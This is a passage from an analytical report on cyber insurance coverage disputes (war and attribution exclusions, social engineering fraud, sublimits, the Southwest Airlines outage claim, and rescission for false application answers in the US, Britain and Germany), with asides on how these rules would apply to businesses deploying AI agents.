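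Later wordings give governments a smaller role in attributing cyber attacks to states. The revised *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* requires both sides to consider any available "objectively reasonable evidence", which may include an official accusation. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) lets the insurer draw a reasonable inference if the affected state hasn't accused anyone, and requires the insurer to prove its case from other evidence if the state takes unreasonably long. The association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists wordings from the insurer Beazley and the broker Marsh that include no method for attribution, so underwriters who use them must tell Lloyd's how they would handle it.

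Clifford Chance expects attribution to cause more disputes than anything else in the new clauses, so the rewrite replaced an argument about the meaning of "hostile" with one about evidence. Exclusions for faults in a vendor's AI model raise a similar problem, with no government to announce whether the model was at fault.

### When a fraud loss is "direct"

Crime policies commonly cover loss resulting directly from the use of a computer to fraudulently cause a transfer of money. This wording plainly covers theft by a hacker who breaks into the accounts system and sends himself money. In the more common fraud, someone posing as a supplier or the chief executive emails an employee, who makes the payment. Insurers have argued that this loss isn't direct because an employee chose to pay.

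Federal appeal courts disagreed about this. A caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details, then sent an email and a forged letter. An employee checked the request by ringing the number on the letter, and Apache lost about $2.4 million. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, ruled for the insurer. According to Security Boulevard's *So You Think You Have Cyber Insurance?*, the court reasoned that the email was merely incidental to the fraud.

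Two other courts ruled for the insured in 2018. Medidata's employees wired $4.8 million after receiving emails that appeared to come from a company executive, and the Second Circuit treated this as computer fraud. American Tooling Center paid about $834,000 to someone impersonating a supplier. Its insurer, Travelers, argued that the employees' own steps broke the chain of causation, but the Sixth Circuit held that a loss can be direct without being immediate.

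Differences in the facts explain some of this. The Medidata fraudsters had manipulated how messages appeared in the company's email system, which is closer to hacking, and the Apache fraud began with a phone call. But American Tooling was an ordinary impersonation, and it is hard to find a difference between it and Apache that would matter to a business buying insurance. Insurers have also won under related clauses. Kratz (2018), in *Cybersecurity*, describes two cases, Brick Warehouse v. Chubb in Canada and Taylor & Lieberman v. Federal in the United States, in which courts refused cover for fraudulent transfers because the victim had known of or consented to the payment instructions.

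Insurers dealt with the uncertainty by treating trickery as a separate risk, usually with a lower limit. This worked for Travelers when SJ Computers sued it. Lanterman (2022) describes how fraudsters got into the company's systems and sent invoices that seemed to come from a known vendor, and the chief executive wired about $600,000. The crime policy had separate agreements covering computer fraud up to $1 million and social engineering fraud (tricking people into acting) up to $100,000. SJ Computers argued for the larger limit. As Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* explains, the Minnesota court dismissed the case because what had happened fit the policy's definition of social engineering fraud. Travelers had lost American Tooling, a case over the same sort of fraud, four years earlier, but this policy limited its payment to at most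 a sixth of the loss.

Cyber policies have adopted the same separate cover, and it can be narrower than it looks. In *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, PLLC v. Spinnaker Insurance Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2026), a law firm had bought cyber insurance because a client required it. In May 2024 a man calling himself David Casteel of Brooks Machinery asked the firm to collect a debt, and he signed its fee agreement in early June. A cheque for $158,850 arrived, apparently from the debtor. The firm deducted its fee and wired $158,425 to "Casteel", and then the cheque bounced. The real Casteel knew nothing about the transaction, and there was no debt.

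The policy's social engineering endorsement covered payments made on an imposter's emailed instruction "purporting to be from" someone who exchanges, or has a contract to exchange, goods or services with the insured. The firm argued that its fake client had signed a fee agreement and so was a client. The court replied that if he was a client, he wasn't an imposter posing as one, and that the real Casteel had never been a client. The firm also argued that the insurer's letters interpreted the clause inconsistently, but the court thought they differed at most about the facts. It found the clause unambiguous and dismissed the claim in March 2026.

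This is probably the correct reading of the clause, but the result is odd. The firm would have been covered if the thief had impersonated an existing client instead of inventing a new one, a distinction few buyers would notice in advance.

The clause also requires that the insured's "employee" relied in good faith on the email. If the wholesaler's agent reads a fake invoice and pays it, no employee has relied on the email, so the wholesaler may lose its cover. The lack of a human decision would have helped the wholesaler under the old computer fraud wording, because insurers' main argument was that a person had authorised the payment.

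### Liability taken on by contract

The insurer won the earliest known ruling on the merits of a dedicated cyber policy after a data breach, according to Ropes & Gray's *Federal Court Decision Underscores Need to Review Insurance Coverage for Cyber Risks* (2016). Hackers had stolen about 60,000 card numbers from customers of P.F. Chang's, a restaurant chain. Its insurer, Federal, paid $1.7 million for the investigation and legal defense, according to Leader's Edge's *The Multi-Million Dollar Hole in P.F. Chang's Cyberliability Insurance* (2016). The dispute was over a further $1.9 million.

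That money was for card-network assessments, which pass on the cost of fraudulent charges after a breach. According to Haynes Boone's *Lessons Learned on Insuring Cyber Risk from P.F. Chang's*, the networks billed Bank of America Merchant Services, which processed the restaurant's card payments and billed P.F. Chang's in turn under their contract. Federal's policy excluded any loss arising from "liability assumed by any insured under any contract or agreement", as quoted in *Cyber Liability Insurance PF Chang v Federal Beware of Contractual Liability*. In May 2016 an Arizona federal judge held that the exclusion clearly applied.

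P.F. Chang's had some reason to feel misled, because Federal's website described insurance for "the full breadth of risks" of doing business with technology (quoted in Anderson Kill's *New World of Cyber Insurance Is Starting to Mature*, 2023). The judge found that both companies were sophisticated and that P.F. Chang's could reasonably expect only what the policy said. P.F. Chang's appealed, and the appeal ended in a settlement in January 2017, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Who Gets Coverage*.

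The clause had worked, so the insurer had no reason to rewrite it. Merchants can buy cover for card-network assessments separately, and BreachExchange's *P.F. Chang's Arizona District Ruling Highlights Potential Pitfalls of Cyber Insurance* describes policies that expressly insure them. The same exclusion may affect businesses that deploy AI agents. A business takes on liability by contract if it promises its customers to make good any error by its agent, or agrees to compensate its software vendor for claims. Such an exclusion is most likely to apply to any money the business owes under the contract but would not have owed under the general law.

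### Two sublimits in Texas

Insurers can also reduce their exposure to a risk with a sublimit. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled in *CiCi Enterprises, LP v. HSB Specialty Insurance Company*, a case that shows how this can fail. CiCi, a pizza chain, had a cyber policy with $3 million of cover for extortion. The policy's last two pages were an endorsement titled "Ransomware Event Sub-Limit", with a figure of $250,000.

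In May 2022 attackers encrypted CiCi's systems and threatened to publish stolen data. They demanded $2 million, and CiCi's negotiators reduced this to $400,000. CiCi put its total losses at more than $1.2 million. HSB agreed that the attack triggered four kinds of cover, including cyber extortion, but paid only $250,000.

The judge held that the sublimit did not apply to extortion cover because it applied "solely with respect to the coverage afforded under this endorsement", and the endorsement provided none. Other endorsements in the same policy named the insuring agreements they changed, so HSB evidently knew how to write one that did. The policy also listed a "Ransomware Event" and an "Extortion Threat" as separate kinds of event, which weakened HSB's argument that one was a type of the other. The judge declared the full $3 million available for the claim, left CiCi's claims for breach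 of contract and unfair practices for trial, and urged both sides to settle.

HSB objected that this reading would leave the endorsement with no effect. HSB has a point, because it's hard to see which losses the endorsement would still limit. But if the wording is ambiguous, Texas courts must accept any reasonable reading the insured offers, even when the insurer's seems more reasonable. HSB could fix the problem by adding one sentence specifying which agreements the sublimit changes.

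Two weeks later another Texas federal court enforced a $250,000 sublimit. Fraudsters had tricked a construction company, Perry & Perry, into wiring nearly $875,000 to a fake vendor account in two payments, according to *Court bars cyber policyholder from claiming double limit* (Souter, 2026). The court held that the sublimit applied once to all cyber crime in the policy period, regardless of the number of transfers, according to Mustafa's *Texas Federal Court Applies Single Sublimit to Cyber Crime Loss*. The policy therefore covered less than 30 percent of Perry & Perry's loss. A policyholders' lawyer says in Barnes & Thornburg's *Arthur Armstrong Featured in Law360 Q&A on Cyberinsurance Sublimit Disputes* (2026) that sublimit disputes over ransomware are becoming more common.

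### An outage without an attacker

Southwest Airlines' claim is the closest of these cases to an agent failure, because nobody attacked the airline. In July 2016 a router failed and the backup didn't take over, as View from the Wing's *Southwest's 2022 Holiday Meltdown Wasn't Their First* explains. The failure disrupted flights for three days, and about 475,000 customers had their journeys cancelled or seriously delayed. Southwest had bought cyber insurance only weeks earlier, including cover for losses incurred "solely as a result of a System Failure".

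Southwest put its losses at more than $77 million. AIG and three other insurers paid the first $50 million. Liberty, which had sold the next $10 million of cover, refused to pay. It challenged five kinds of cost worth about $35 million. Without them, the covered loss would be under $50 million and Liberty would owe nothing. Liberty mainly argued that Southwest had chosen to incur these costs, so the outage was not their only cause. A Texas district judge agreed in 2022. The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Southwest Airlines Company v. Liberty Insurance Underwriters, Incorporated* (Graves, 2024), but did not decide how much Southwest should get.

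| Disputed cost | Amount | The Fifth Circuit's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Half-price promotional codes | $16.6 million | May be a windfall, since unaffected people could use them |
| Refunds for hotels, buses and rental cars | $7.4 million | Liberty must explain why these don't count as limiting the damage |
| Travel vouchers | $6.6 million | None specific |
| Frequent flyer points | $3.6 million | None specific |
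| Extra week of advertising for a sale | $1.2 million | May be a windfall, since the interruption to the campaign lasted a day |

The policy had two tests of causation. One was in its definition of loss, which included costs that Southwest would not have incurred "but for" an interruption of its business. The court called this test lenient. The vouchers meet it because Southwest wouldn't have handed them out if its flights had run normally, and the other four items meet it too.

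The word "solely" is harder to satisfy. Liberty argued that Southwest's decision to compensate its customers was a separate and more direct cause. Graves looked to Texas injury cases, including one in which a man was shot, developed gangrene and lost his foot. The gunshot was the sole cause of the loss because the gangrene followed from it. Southwest's decisions likewise followed from the outage. An insured still has to show that the outage caused each cost, and it can't end up better off than if the outage had never happened.

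Liberty also relied on exclusions for "consequential damages" and for liability to third parties. It argued that the first excluded every cost that didn't follow directly and immediately from the outage. The court replied that this reading would leave cover for little more than the repair bill, even though other parts of the policy covered up to 120 days of lost income. It rejected the third-party argument because Liberty's reading would have cancelled the policy's express cover for payroll and regulatory fines. Courts try not to read an exclusion so broadly that the insured has paid for almost no cover. This could matter to a deployer whose policy covers agent failures in one section and seems to exclude them in another.

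On the court's figures, Southwest could recover money from Liberty without winning on every disputed item. About $42 million of its losses are not in dispute. If it lost on the promotional codes and the advertising but won on the other three items, its covered loss would be about $59 million, and Liberty would owe roughly $9 million.

In *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Liberty Insurance Underwriters Inc* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas recommended interpreting "but for" in the policy to mean "except for". A district judge accepted the recommendation on 27 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) presents this as a victory for policyholders, but the ruling was narrow. Liberty hadn't offered another definition, and the magistrate judge stressed that he was not deciding whether the policy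 covered any of the expenses. Southwest still has to satisfy the policy's "solely" requirement and its other terms.

The bad-faith claim survived, which may put more pressure on Liberty. Southwest has to prove that Liberty knew, or should have known, that coverage was reasonably clear. Liberty had insisted that the outage wasn't a "but for" cause of four of the five costs, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit found enough evidence for a trial on whether Liberty had a reasonable basis for refusing the claim. When the case returned to the district court, Liberty repeated the argument, largely by copying its earlier brief. The magistrate judge answered that a lower court can't reopen a point the appeals court has decided.

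If Southwest proves a knowing violation of Texas insurance law, it could recover up to three times its damages. Texas law also requires insurers to pay 18 percent yearly interest on claims they wrongly delay. The magistrate judge added that Liberty couldn't avoid this law by citing missing documents that hadn't affected its decision. That reasoning might help a deployer with incomplete agent logs. However, the parties were still arguing about the meaning of "but for" more than nine years after the outage.

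These rulings would only partly help the wholesaler from the earlier example. Suppose it sends its underpaid suppliers goodwill payments after its agent misreads their invoices. The payments would pass the "but for" test if the agent's error counted as the interruption. But Southwest's policy required an "actual and measurable interruption or suspension" of the business, and the wholesaler's business carried on. The word "solely" could also be a problem, because the Fifth Circuit looked for the event that started the chain, and an insurer could argue that this was the supplier's new invoice layout, not a failure of the wholesaler's system.

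### Whether insurers lose once and then rewrite

A common account of insurance law is that unclear wording helps the insured once, and then the insurer fixes it. The email fraud cases fit this best. Insurers lost Medidata and American Tooling, and Travelers then won under a form with separate social engineering cover. Merck fits only loosely, because insurers began redrafting before the ruling and did so for a different kind of policy.

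Other cases don't fit this pattern. Apache lost a dispute over much the same wording that later helped Medidata and American Tooling, so the insured doesn't always win even the first case. P.F. Chang's lost the first important case about a cyber policy because the exclusion was clear. In Gore, the law firm claimed that the clause was ambiguous but couldn't identify the ambiguous words, and the court refused to find an ambiguity for it.

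CiCi suggests that insurers can also make mistakes when they rewrite policies. HSB wrote its endorsement to narrow an older promise of cover, but drafted it so carelessly that the promise still applied. Since insurers don't share a standard form, many other policies may contain the same mistake. Southwest succeeded less because any one word was unclear than because the court refused to let exclusions cancel the rest of the policy, which is harder for insurers to draft around. Liberty could explicitly exclude voluntary payments to customers in future, but airlines could then see the gap and buy cover elsewhere.

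Insurers are quickly writing new exclusions for AI agents. Some will probably fail the way HSB's did, particularly endorsements that don't identify the cover they change. Deployers that have their losses early and can afford years of litigation will benefit from these failures, while a small wholesaler is more likely to accept a poor settlement. Exclusions as broad and plain as the one in P.F. Chang's should hold up in court from the start.

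These rulings are discouraging for safety mainly because they depended so little on how careful the policyholder had been. The Apache court noted that the company had not properly checked the new bank details, but otherwise the results depended on what counts as hostile, who counts as a client and which page a sublimit modifies. In the earlier formula, the chance of an unpaid claim is therefore about the same with or without a safeguard. An approval step might have stopped the law firm's payment, but it would not have changed whether the loss was covered, because the client was invented.

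## Disputes over promised security controls and false statements

The policyholder's care matters much more once the insurer rereads the application form. The usual dispute begins with a ransomware attack. The insurer's investigators trace the attackers' route and find a server that lacked a safeguard. They then check the application, where the policyholder had answered "yes" a few months earlier when asked about that safeguard. Few of these disputes end in a judgment. The most famous one, between Travelers and International Control Services (ICS), ended after about seven weeks.

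### A firewall and a server

In early 2022, ICS, an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, with about 150 employees, applied to Travelers for a $1 million cyber policy. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* quotes the application question that led to the dispute: "Indicate whether the Applicant requires multi-factor authentication for administrative or privileged access?" ICS answered yes. In a separate attestation, it also said it required this for "All internal & remote admin access to organization's endpoints/servers". (Endpoints are laptops and other devices that people work on.) According to Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had made the same claim about email and remote access to its network.

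The policy began on 4 April 2022, and ransomware hit ICS in May. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers' investigators concluded ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. Travelers sued on 6 July, saying it would never have sold the policy had it known this, and asked the court to cancel the policy from the start.

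According to Insurance Journal, ICS conceded on 26 August and joined its insurer in asking the court to declare the policy void from the start, with no cover for any past, present or future claim, and each side agreed to pay its own legal costs. The court entered the order four days later.

No judge decided whether ICS's answers were false, what the question meant or whether the answers were material, so the case shows only that one company chose to give up a $1 million policy rather than fight for it. People in the industry still often describe it as a ruling. Law360's *Travelers Property Casualty Company of America v. International Control Services Inc* lists it under an article on the "Biggest Cyber Coverage Decisions Of 2022". Bortnick and Meer's *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers* acknowledges that the parties agreed on the outcome, but then predicts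 the effects of "the Travelers decision".

Travelers might have lost. Taft points out that the application question never mentions servers. The attestation does, but Taft suggests that a password plus a security badge for the server room could count as two factors. That seems strained, since the attestation also covered remote access. A better argument is that ICS's signatory certified the answers only to the best of his "knowledge and belief". Under a 2003 Illinois Supreme Court ruling, *Golden Rule v. Schwartz*, an insurer that uses such wording must prove that the applicant knew or believed the answer was false. A chief executive who had never asked how staff logged in to the servers would have had a decent defence.

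The missing control, a second login step, was at least relevant to the loss. Attackers had already broken into ICS in December 2020 with an administrator's username and password, the kind of attack this control is meant to stop. If the May 2022 attackers also used a stolen password, a second login step might well have kept them out.

Travelers could also have checked ICS's statements. ICS had told it about the 2020 attack and said that security had since improved. Bortnick and Meer advise insurers to do more checking, and mention outside scans and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. An outside scan might not have revealed how administrators logged in to servers inside the network, but Travelers could have asked for a screenshot of the settings. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance Policy Misrepresentations* argues that failing to validate such statements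 is costly for both parties, though in this case ICS bore nearly all the cost.

### A promise to keep controls running

In 2015, Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a hospital operator whose $4.125 million settlement it had funded. Columbia went further than Travelers by arguing that Cottage had broken a continuing promise as well as given false answers. Columbia's policy had an exclusion headed "Failure to Follow Minimum Required Practices". It applied if Cottage failed "to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls identified in the Insured's application", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by Covington, a law firm whose insurance lawyers represent policyholders.

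The exclusion turned everything on the application form into a year-round obligation. Columbia alleged that Cottage had falsely claimed that it replaced the factory settings on its systems, regularly checked and maintained security patches, and examined its security vendor's safeguards with a certain degree of care. It also argued that, under the policy's wording, even a negligent mistake about a material fact was enough to void the policy.

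A federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2015 without deciding any of this, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first. So this case doesn't show whether a court would enforce the exclusion either.

Cottage's alleged failures were probably not equally important. The 2013 breach exposed patients' medical records to the public, which could plausibly happen if a system was left on its factory settings. Columbia would probably have struggled to show that a more thorough review of the vendor would have made a difference. The exclusion covers losses from failing to implement the listed controls, which suggests some causal link, but the right to void the policy doesn't require one. Columbia could have tested for some of these failures in advance, since factory settings on an internet-facing system are often visible from outside.

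A promise like Cottage's also discourages candour. Each safeguard a hospital lists on its form adds a way to break the promise during the year, so the hospital has a reason to list fewer, just as the firm in the earlier example avoids promising an approval step.

### Hamilton's $5 million

On 25 February 2024, attackers got into Hamilton, Ontario's computer network through an internet-facing server. They disabled about 80 percent of the network and demanded roughly C$18.5 million. The city refused to pay and rebuilt its systems, mostly from backups. By 30 June 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million, according to ISACA's *How Assumptions Drive Up the Cost of Cyberattacks*, including about C$14 million on outside experts.

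On 30 July 2025, staff in Hamilton, Ontario, told councillors that the insurer had refused the city's cyberattack claim. Global News' *Ontario city facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025) reports that the policy didn't cover losses where the absence of multi-factor authentication was the root cause of the breach. The city hadn't finished installing multi-factor authentication. Hamilton paid for an outside review, which found that the refusal followed the policy, and the city didn't sue.

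CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025) and similar headlines make the insurer's refusal look more expensive than it was. The local broadcaster CHCH puts the refused claim at $5 million, so taxpayers would have paid more than $13 million even if the insurer had covered the claim in full.

Hamilton is the best case for the insurers. The exclusion applied only if the missing control caused the loss, so the policy would still have covered a breach through some other weakness. The insurer also gave the city more than a year's warning before the attack by asking for multi-factor authentication in late 2022, and Brad Clark, a councillor, said the city knew in 2023 that it didn't comply.

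But the warning didn't work. Clark complained that staff hadn't told the council, so the people who controlled the budget apparently didn't know the cover was at risk. An incentive has to reach people who can act on it, and in a large organisation a policy clause may not be enough to do that. Hamilton has since improved its controls and renewed its insurance. The insurer could probably have got the same result more cheaply by requiring proof of compliance before each renewal.

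### When a false answer voids a policy

American courts have published very few contested rulings on rescinding cyber policies. The three newer cyber decisions that Halprin and colleagues discuss concerned causation and the scope of coverage. A judge faced with a case like ICS's would therefore borrow rules from other kinds of insurance, and those rules vary by state.

Illinois lets an insurer void a policy if the applicant meant to deceive it or if the false answer was material, so an honest mistake can be enough. In Texas, the insurer has to prove that the applicant intended to deceive it, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 life insurance case.

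In September 2025, an Illinois federal court rescinded a professional liability policy in *Call One v. Berkley* because the policyholder had omitted a material fact. When Call One, a telecommunications company, renewed the policy in 2018, it didn't disclose that the City of Chicago was auditing its taxes. It left blank a question about whether anything had changed in the claims or circumstances it had reported before. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025) explains that the underwriter's testimony that he had relied on the application wasn't enough to establish materiality, because he didn't say he would have refused the application or charged more. The court still found the omission material because any reasonably careful person who learned of the audit would "at the very least, reconsider" the premium.

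This rule is severe because an insured can lose all of its cover over a fact that would have raised the price by only a tenth. How long the insurer takes to notice also matters little. Berkley sought rescission four years after the renewal, and the court accepted the delay because Berkley hadn't known about the problem earlier.

In February 2026 a New York federal court let an insurer rescind a Tulsa hotel's policy after a security guard shot and killed a guest. *Court OKs Policy Rescission In Hotel Shooting Coverage Suit* (Patti, 2026) reports that the hotel had misrepresented whether it had armed guards. The false answer concerned what caused the harm. Illinois and New York courts don't generally require such a link, so it may be a coincidence that the result seems fair.

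Some insurers have written policies that let them deny a claim over any false statement, material or not. In *Mt. Hawley v. Beach Cruiser*, two renters fell from a balcony in Charleston, South Carolina, when the railing collapsed. The owner's general liability policy excluded every claim if the application contained any "incorrect, false, inaccurate or incomplete information". The owner had said it didn't rent out any of its properties by the day or week, but three of its 30 properties were on short-term rental sites, and the injured renters had rented the house for a long weekend.

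Under a New York statute, a misrepresentation can't defeat an insurance claim unless it is material. Carlton Fields' *New York Federal Court Enforces Exclusion Barring Coverage for Claims* explains that the court enforced the exclusion without considering whether the answer was material. The court reasoned that the statute limits an insurer's power to cancel cover, and under this exclusion there was no cover to cancel. The owner argued that its answer was reasonably accurate because so few properties were involved, but the court called the answer "100% false".

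This reasoning leaves the statute with little effect, because any insurer can copy the exclusion. Renting the property out for a long weekend presumably didn't weaken the railing, although short-term guests may well be riskier in general. A company with hundreds of servers will find it very hard to answer a question containing the word "any" or "all" without some error. The law firm Bird & Bird describes insurance application forms that ask about multi-factor authentication for all software applications and APIs, the connections through which programs use one another. After an attack, investigators find that self-hosted, specialist and open-source software often lacks it. An exclusion like Mt. Hawley's would let the insurer refuse a claim because any one of those programs lacked it.

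### Britain's proportionate reduction

British law used to be as severe as the American rules, but the Insurance Act 2015 softened it for businesses. Applicants now have a duty of "fair presentation", which requires them to disclose what a prudent insurer would want to know. Their material statements of fact must be "substantially correct", so small errors don't breach the duty. The insurer must also show that a correct answer would have changed its decision or its terms.

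What happens next depends on the applicant's state of mind. If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can void the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium. Otherwise the court asks what the insurer would have done with the right information:

- If it would have refused the business, it can void the policy but must return the premium.
- If it would have insisted on different terms, such as an extra exclusion, the policy applies as if it contained them.
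- If it would have charged more, it can reduce the claim in proportion.

Suppose the wholesaler paid £40,000 for a policy that would have cost £50,000 if it had answered correctly. It paid 80 percent of the proper premium, so it would receive 80 percent of its claim, or £400,000 on a loss of £500,000.

This ties the penalty to the insurer's own view of the safeguard. An insurer that would have given only a 2 percent discount for an approval step can't deny the whole claim because the step was missing. That is fair to the insured, but such a small penalty adds little incentive to install the safeguard. The rule helps the insured least with the most common controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which insurers now usually make a condition of cover. An insurer in Travelers' position would say that it would have refused the application had it known the control was missing. If the court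 believes the insurer, the applicant gets only its premium back.

The Act deals separately with promises in the policy itself. Breach of a warranty now suspends cover instead of ending it, and cover resumes once the insured corrects the breach. Under section 11, if a term is meant to reduce a particular kind of loss, the insurer can't rely on a breach that could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. For example, a wholesaler that had promised to keep a burglar alarm working could still claim for a fire even if the alarm was broken.

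Section 11 doesn't apply to false answers on the application. A business that breaks a promise about a safeguard irrelevant to the loss is therefore better protected than one that described the same safeguard wrongly before it bought the policy. Perhaps the only good reason for this difference is that the false answer affected the insurer's decision to sell. The Act also stops insurers from using one general clause to turn every answer on a form into a warranty. But businesses can agree to give up many of its other protections if the insurer makes the harsher terms clear, so an exclusion like Mt. Hawley's might be enforceable in Britain too.

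### Two German courts and the same questions

Two German cases had opposite results, although the businesses had given the same answers to the same questions. Both businesses bought cyber insurance in spring 2020 and confirmed that all "stationary and mobile work computers" had up-to-date malware protection. They also confirmed that they installed security updates promptly and used only products that the manufacturer still updated. Both were running old servers that no longer received updates.

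In the case before the Tübingen regional court, an employee opened an email attachment that looked like an invoice. Ransomware spread from his laptop to much of the company's network in late May 2020, less than two months after the policy began. At least 11 of the company's servers were out of date. The insurer rescinded the policy within days.

The court ruled for the company in May 2023. The insurer's questionnaire mentioned work computers but not servers, so the answer about malware protection wasn't false. The answer about updates may have been false, but the court didn't consider it fraudulent. Before the sale, a representative of the agency that arranged the insurance had attended a presentation at the company's offices, where the company disclosed its outdated systems. Höld explains in *Arglistanfechtung in der Cyberversicherung* that staff left with the impression that the insurer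 didn't expect much security.

Unless the insured committed fraud, German law, unlike Illinois law, requires the insurer to pay if a false answer had no effect on whether the loss happened or how large it was. The company proved there was no such effect, according to Clyde & Co's *First cyber insurance case law in Germany* (2023). The insurer also wanted to pay less on the grounds of gross negligence, citing the lack of two-factor authentication and monitoring. The court refused because these weaknesses already existed when the insurer sold the policy, and the insurer could have asked about them.

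This ruling makes the insurer bear the consequences of not asking, which should encourage insurers to ask better questions, but it also gives the insured less reason to replace its servers. Clyde & Co doubts that other courts will accept the reasoning on gross negligence. *Die Cyberversicherung* (Promok, 2026) lists an appeal decision for the other German case but none for this one.

That other case began in the Kiel regional court. The insured was a timber wholesaler with an online shop, more than 400 employees and annual sales of €143.5 million. Its head of IT answered the questions through the insurer's website. In autumn 2020 an attacker got in through the shop's server, which ran a 2008 version of Windows and had no virus scanner. Another central server, which controlled access for more than 70 users, had not been updated since March 2019. The wholesaler claimed about €500,000.

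In May 2024 the Kiel court ruled for the insurer. It held that a business buying cyber insurance would understand "work computers" to include servers, because a network is only as secure as its weakest part. Lalani (2024), in *Rechtsprechung Cyberversicherung 2024*, compares this with the Tübingen court's opposite reading of the same words. The wholesaler also argued that its answer about updates was true because the manufacturer still offered them for a fee. The wholesaler hadn't bought any, and the court was not persuaded.

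The harder issue was fraud. The head of IT testified that he hadn't thought of the old servers, and that he had relied on an employee and an outside contractor to keep the network secure. The court found that he knew he didn't know whether his answers were right, but not that he knew they were wrong. German lawyers call this answering *ins Blaue hinein* ("into the blue"), and it can count as fraud if the applicant realises that the answer may be false and may influence the insurer.

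The appeal court in Schleswig agreed. It stressed that the wholesaler had its own IT department and could easily have checked, and that a commercial insurer asking precise questions can expect more than guesses. According to Heuking's *Cyber insurance* (2025), the court measured the company against official German guidance, which calls for a plan for managing updates and clear responsibility for carrying it out. The court dismissed the appeal in January 2025. Höld (2025), in *Vorsicht, Quishing!*, said in March that nobody had served a further appeal, so the ruling was probably final.

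An insured who committed fraud can't argue that the false answer made no difference. The University of Cologne's *Der arglistige Versicherungsnehmer* (2024) gives deterrence as the reason for this exception. Fraud also frees the insurer from the formal requirements of an ordinary rescission, which are that it asked its questions in text form, warned the applicant about the consequences of false answers, and acted within a month of discovering the breach. The Kiel court didn't need to decide whether the insurer had met these requirements. Insurers therefore have a strong incentive to call a careless answer fraudulent.

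The wholesaler might have lost anyway, since the attacker got in through the outdated server. The insurer might also have found the old software by scanning the online shop before selling the policy. But the Kiel rule has a benefit, because a head of IT who has to check before answering will sometimes find a forgotten server and replace it. Krahn (2025), in *Cyber-Versicherung*, advises companies to check their systems before answering and to document the check. In Illinois, however, a signatory may be better off not checking when the form has "knowledge and belief" wording.

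An insurer might ask a deployer whether its agent can resist instructions hidden in emails. Most deployers would have to rely on what the vendor told them, much as the head of IT in the Kiel case relied on his contractor. A German court could treat an unqualified "yes" as a guess, so the safer answer would describe what the vendor claimed and what the deployer had tested itself.

### One mistake under seven rules

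Suppose a wholesaler tells its insurer that all its administrators use multi-factor authentication, but it has overlooked one old server. It later claims $500,000. The table shows what the wholesaler would receive, ignoring the retention and assuming, unless stated otherwise, that the insurer would not have sold the policy if it had known about the server.

| Rule | Attack came through the old server | Attack had nothing to do with it |
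|---|---|---|
| Illinois, material mistake | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exclusion for any false answer, as in Beach Cruiser | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exclusion tied to the root cause, as in Hamilton | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Britain, honest mistake, insurer would have refused | Nothing | Nothing |
| Britain, honest mistake, insurer would have charged 25 percent more | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Germany, gross negligence | Nothing | $500,000 |
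| Germany, fraud, including a guess | Nothing | Nothing |

Only the Hamilton exclusion and the German negligence rule distinguish between the two attacks. They give the wholesaler a reason to protect the server because of the losses it might cause. Most of the other rules depend on whether the form was accurate, and the wholesaler can make it accurate by either protecting the server or disclosing it. Disclosure reduces the risk only if the insurer acts on the answer.

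### What honest customers gain

Insurers have a good argument for strict rules because false answers make honest customers pay more. In the earlier example, careful deployers pay about $50,000 a year too much if careless ones lie about their safeguards. If the insurer can cancel the careless deployers' policies when they file claims, it no longer has to recover those losses from everyone else.

The same argument supports some strictness about honest mistakes. Intent is hard to prove, and an insurer that always had to prove it would pay many applicants who had lied. A rule that also punishes carelessness gives applicants a reason to check their answers. Requiring a causal link would often let applicants gain by lying, because one that lied about five safeguards would lose its cover only if an attacker exploited the absence of one of them. That is a reasonable defence of the German fraud exception.

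This argument is a weaker defence of the Beach Cruiser exclusion. An immaterial answer by definition wouldn't have changed the insurer's price or decision, so it doesn't make honest customers pay more. Cancelling a liability policy can also hurt people who never saw the form. If the owner of the Charleston house can't pay the injured renters, the renters bear the loss along with the owner.

The argument also assumes that true answers help insurers identify safer customers, which is no longer so for multi-factor authentication (MFA). *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 90 to 100 percent of organisations using an application tool from the broker Marsh now say they have it. Marsh concluded in 2025 that merely having it was "no longer a strong risk differentiator".

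Hinton also describes a manufacturer that lost £150,000 even though it required multi-factor authentication on every account. The company allowed codes sent by text message. An attacker intercepted the chief financial officer's login details, took over the account and sent fraudulent transfers. Nobody had confirmed the payments through a separate channel. The company could have truthfully answered "yes" to the standard question, so its cover would have been safe.

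Lalani gives a simpler example, in which an insurer asks whether a business protects its networks with passwords and has written rules telling staff to change them. The passwords are three digits long, and nobody changes them. On Lalani's reading of German law, the quality of a safeguard doesn't matter if the insurer didn't ask about it, so answering yes may well be good enough.

Insurers' questions about AI agents could fail in the same way. A wholesaler can truthfully say that a person approves every large payment even if that person clicks "approve" 300 times an hour. To find out whether payments are really being checked, an insurer has to ask how many each person reviews and how often they reject one.

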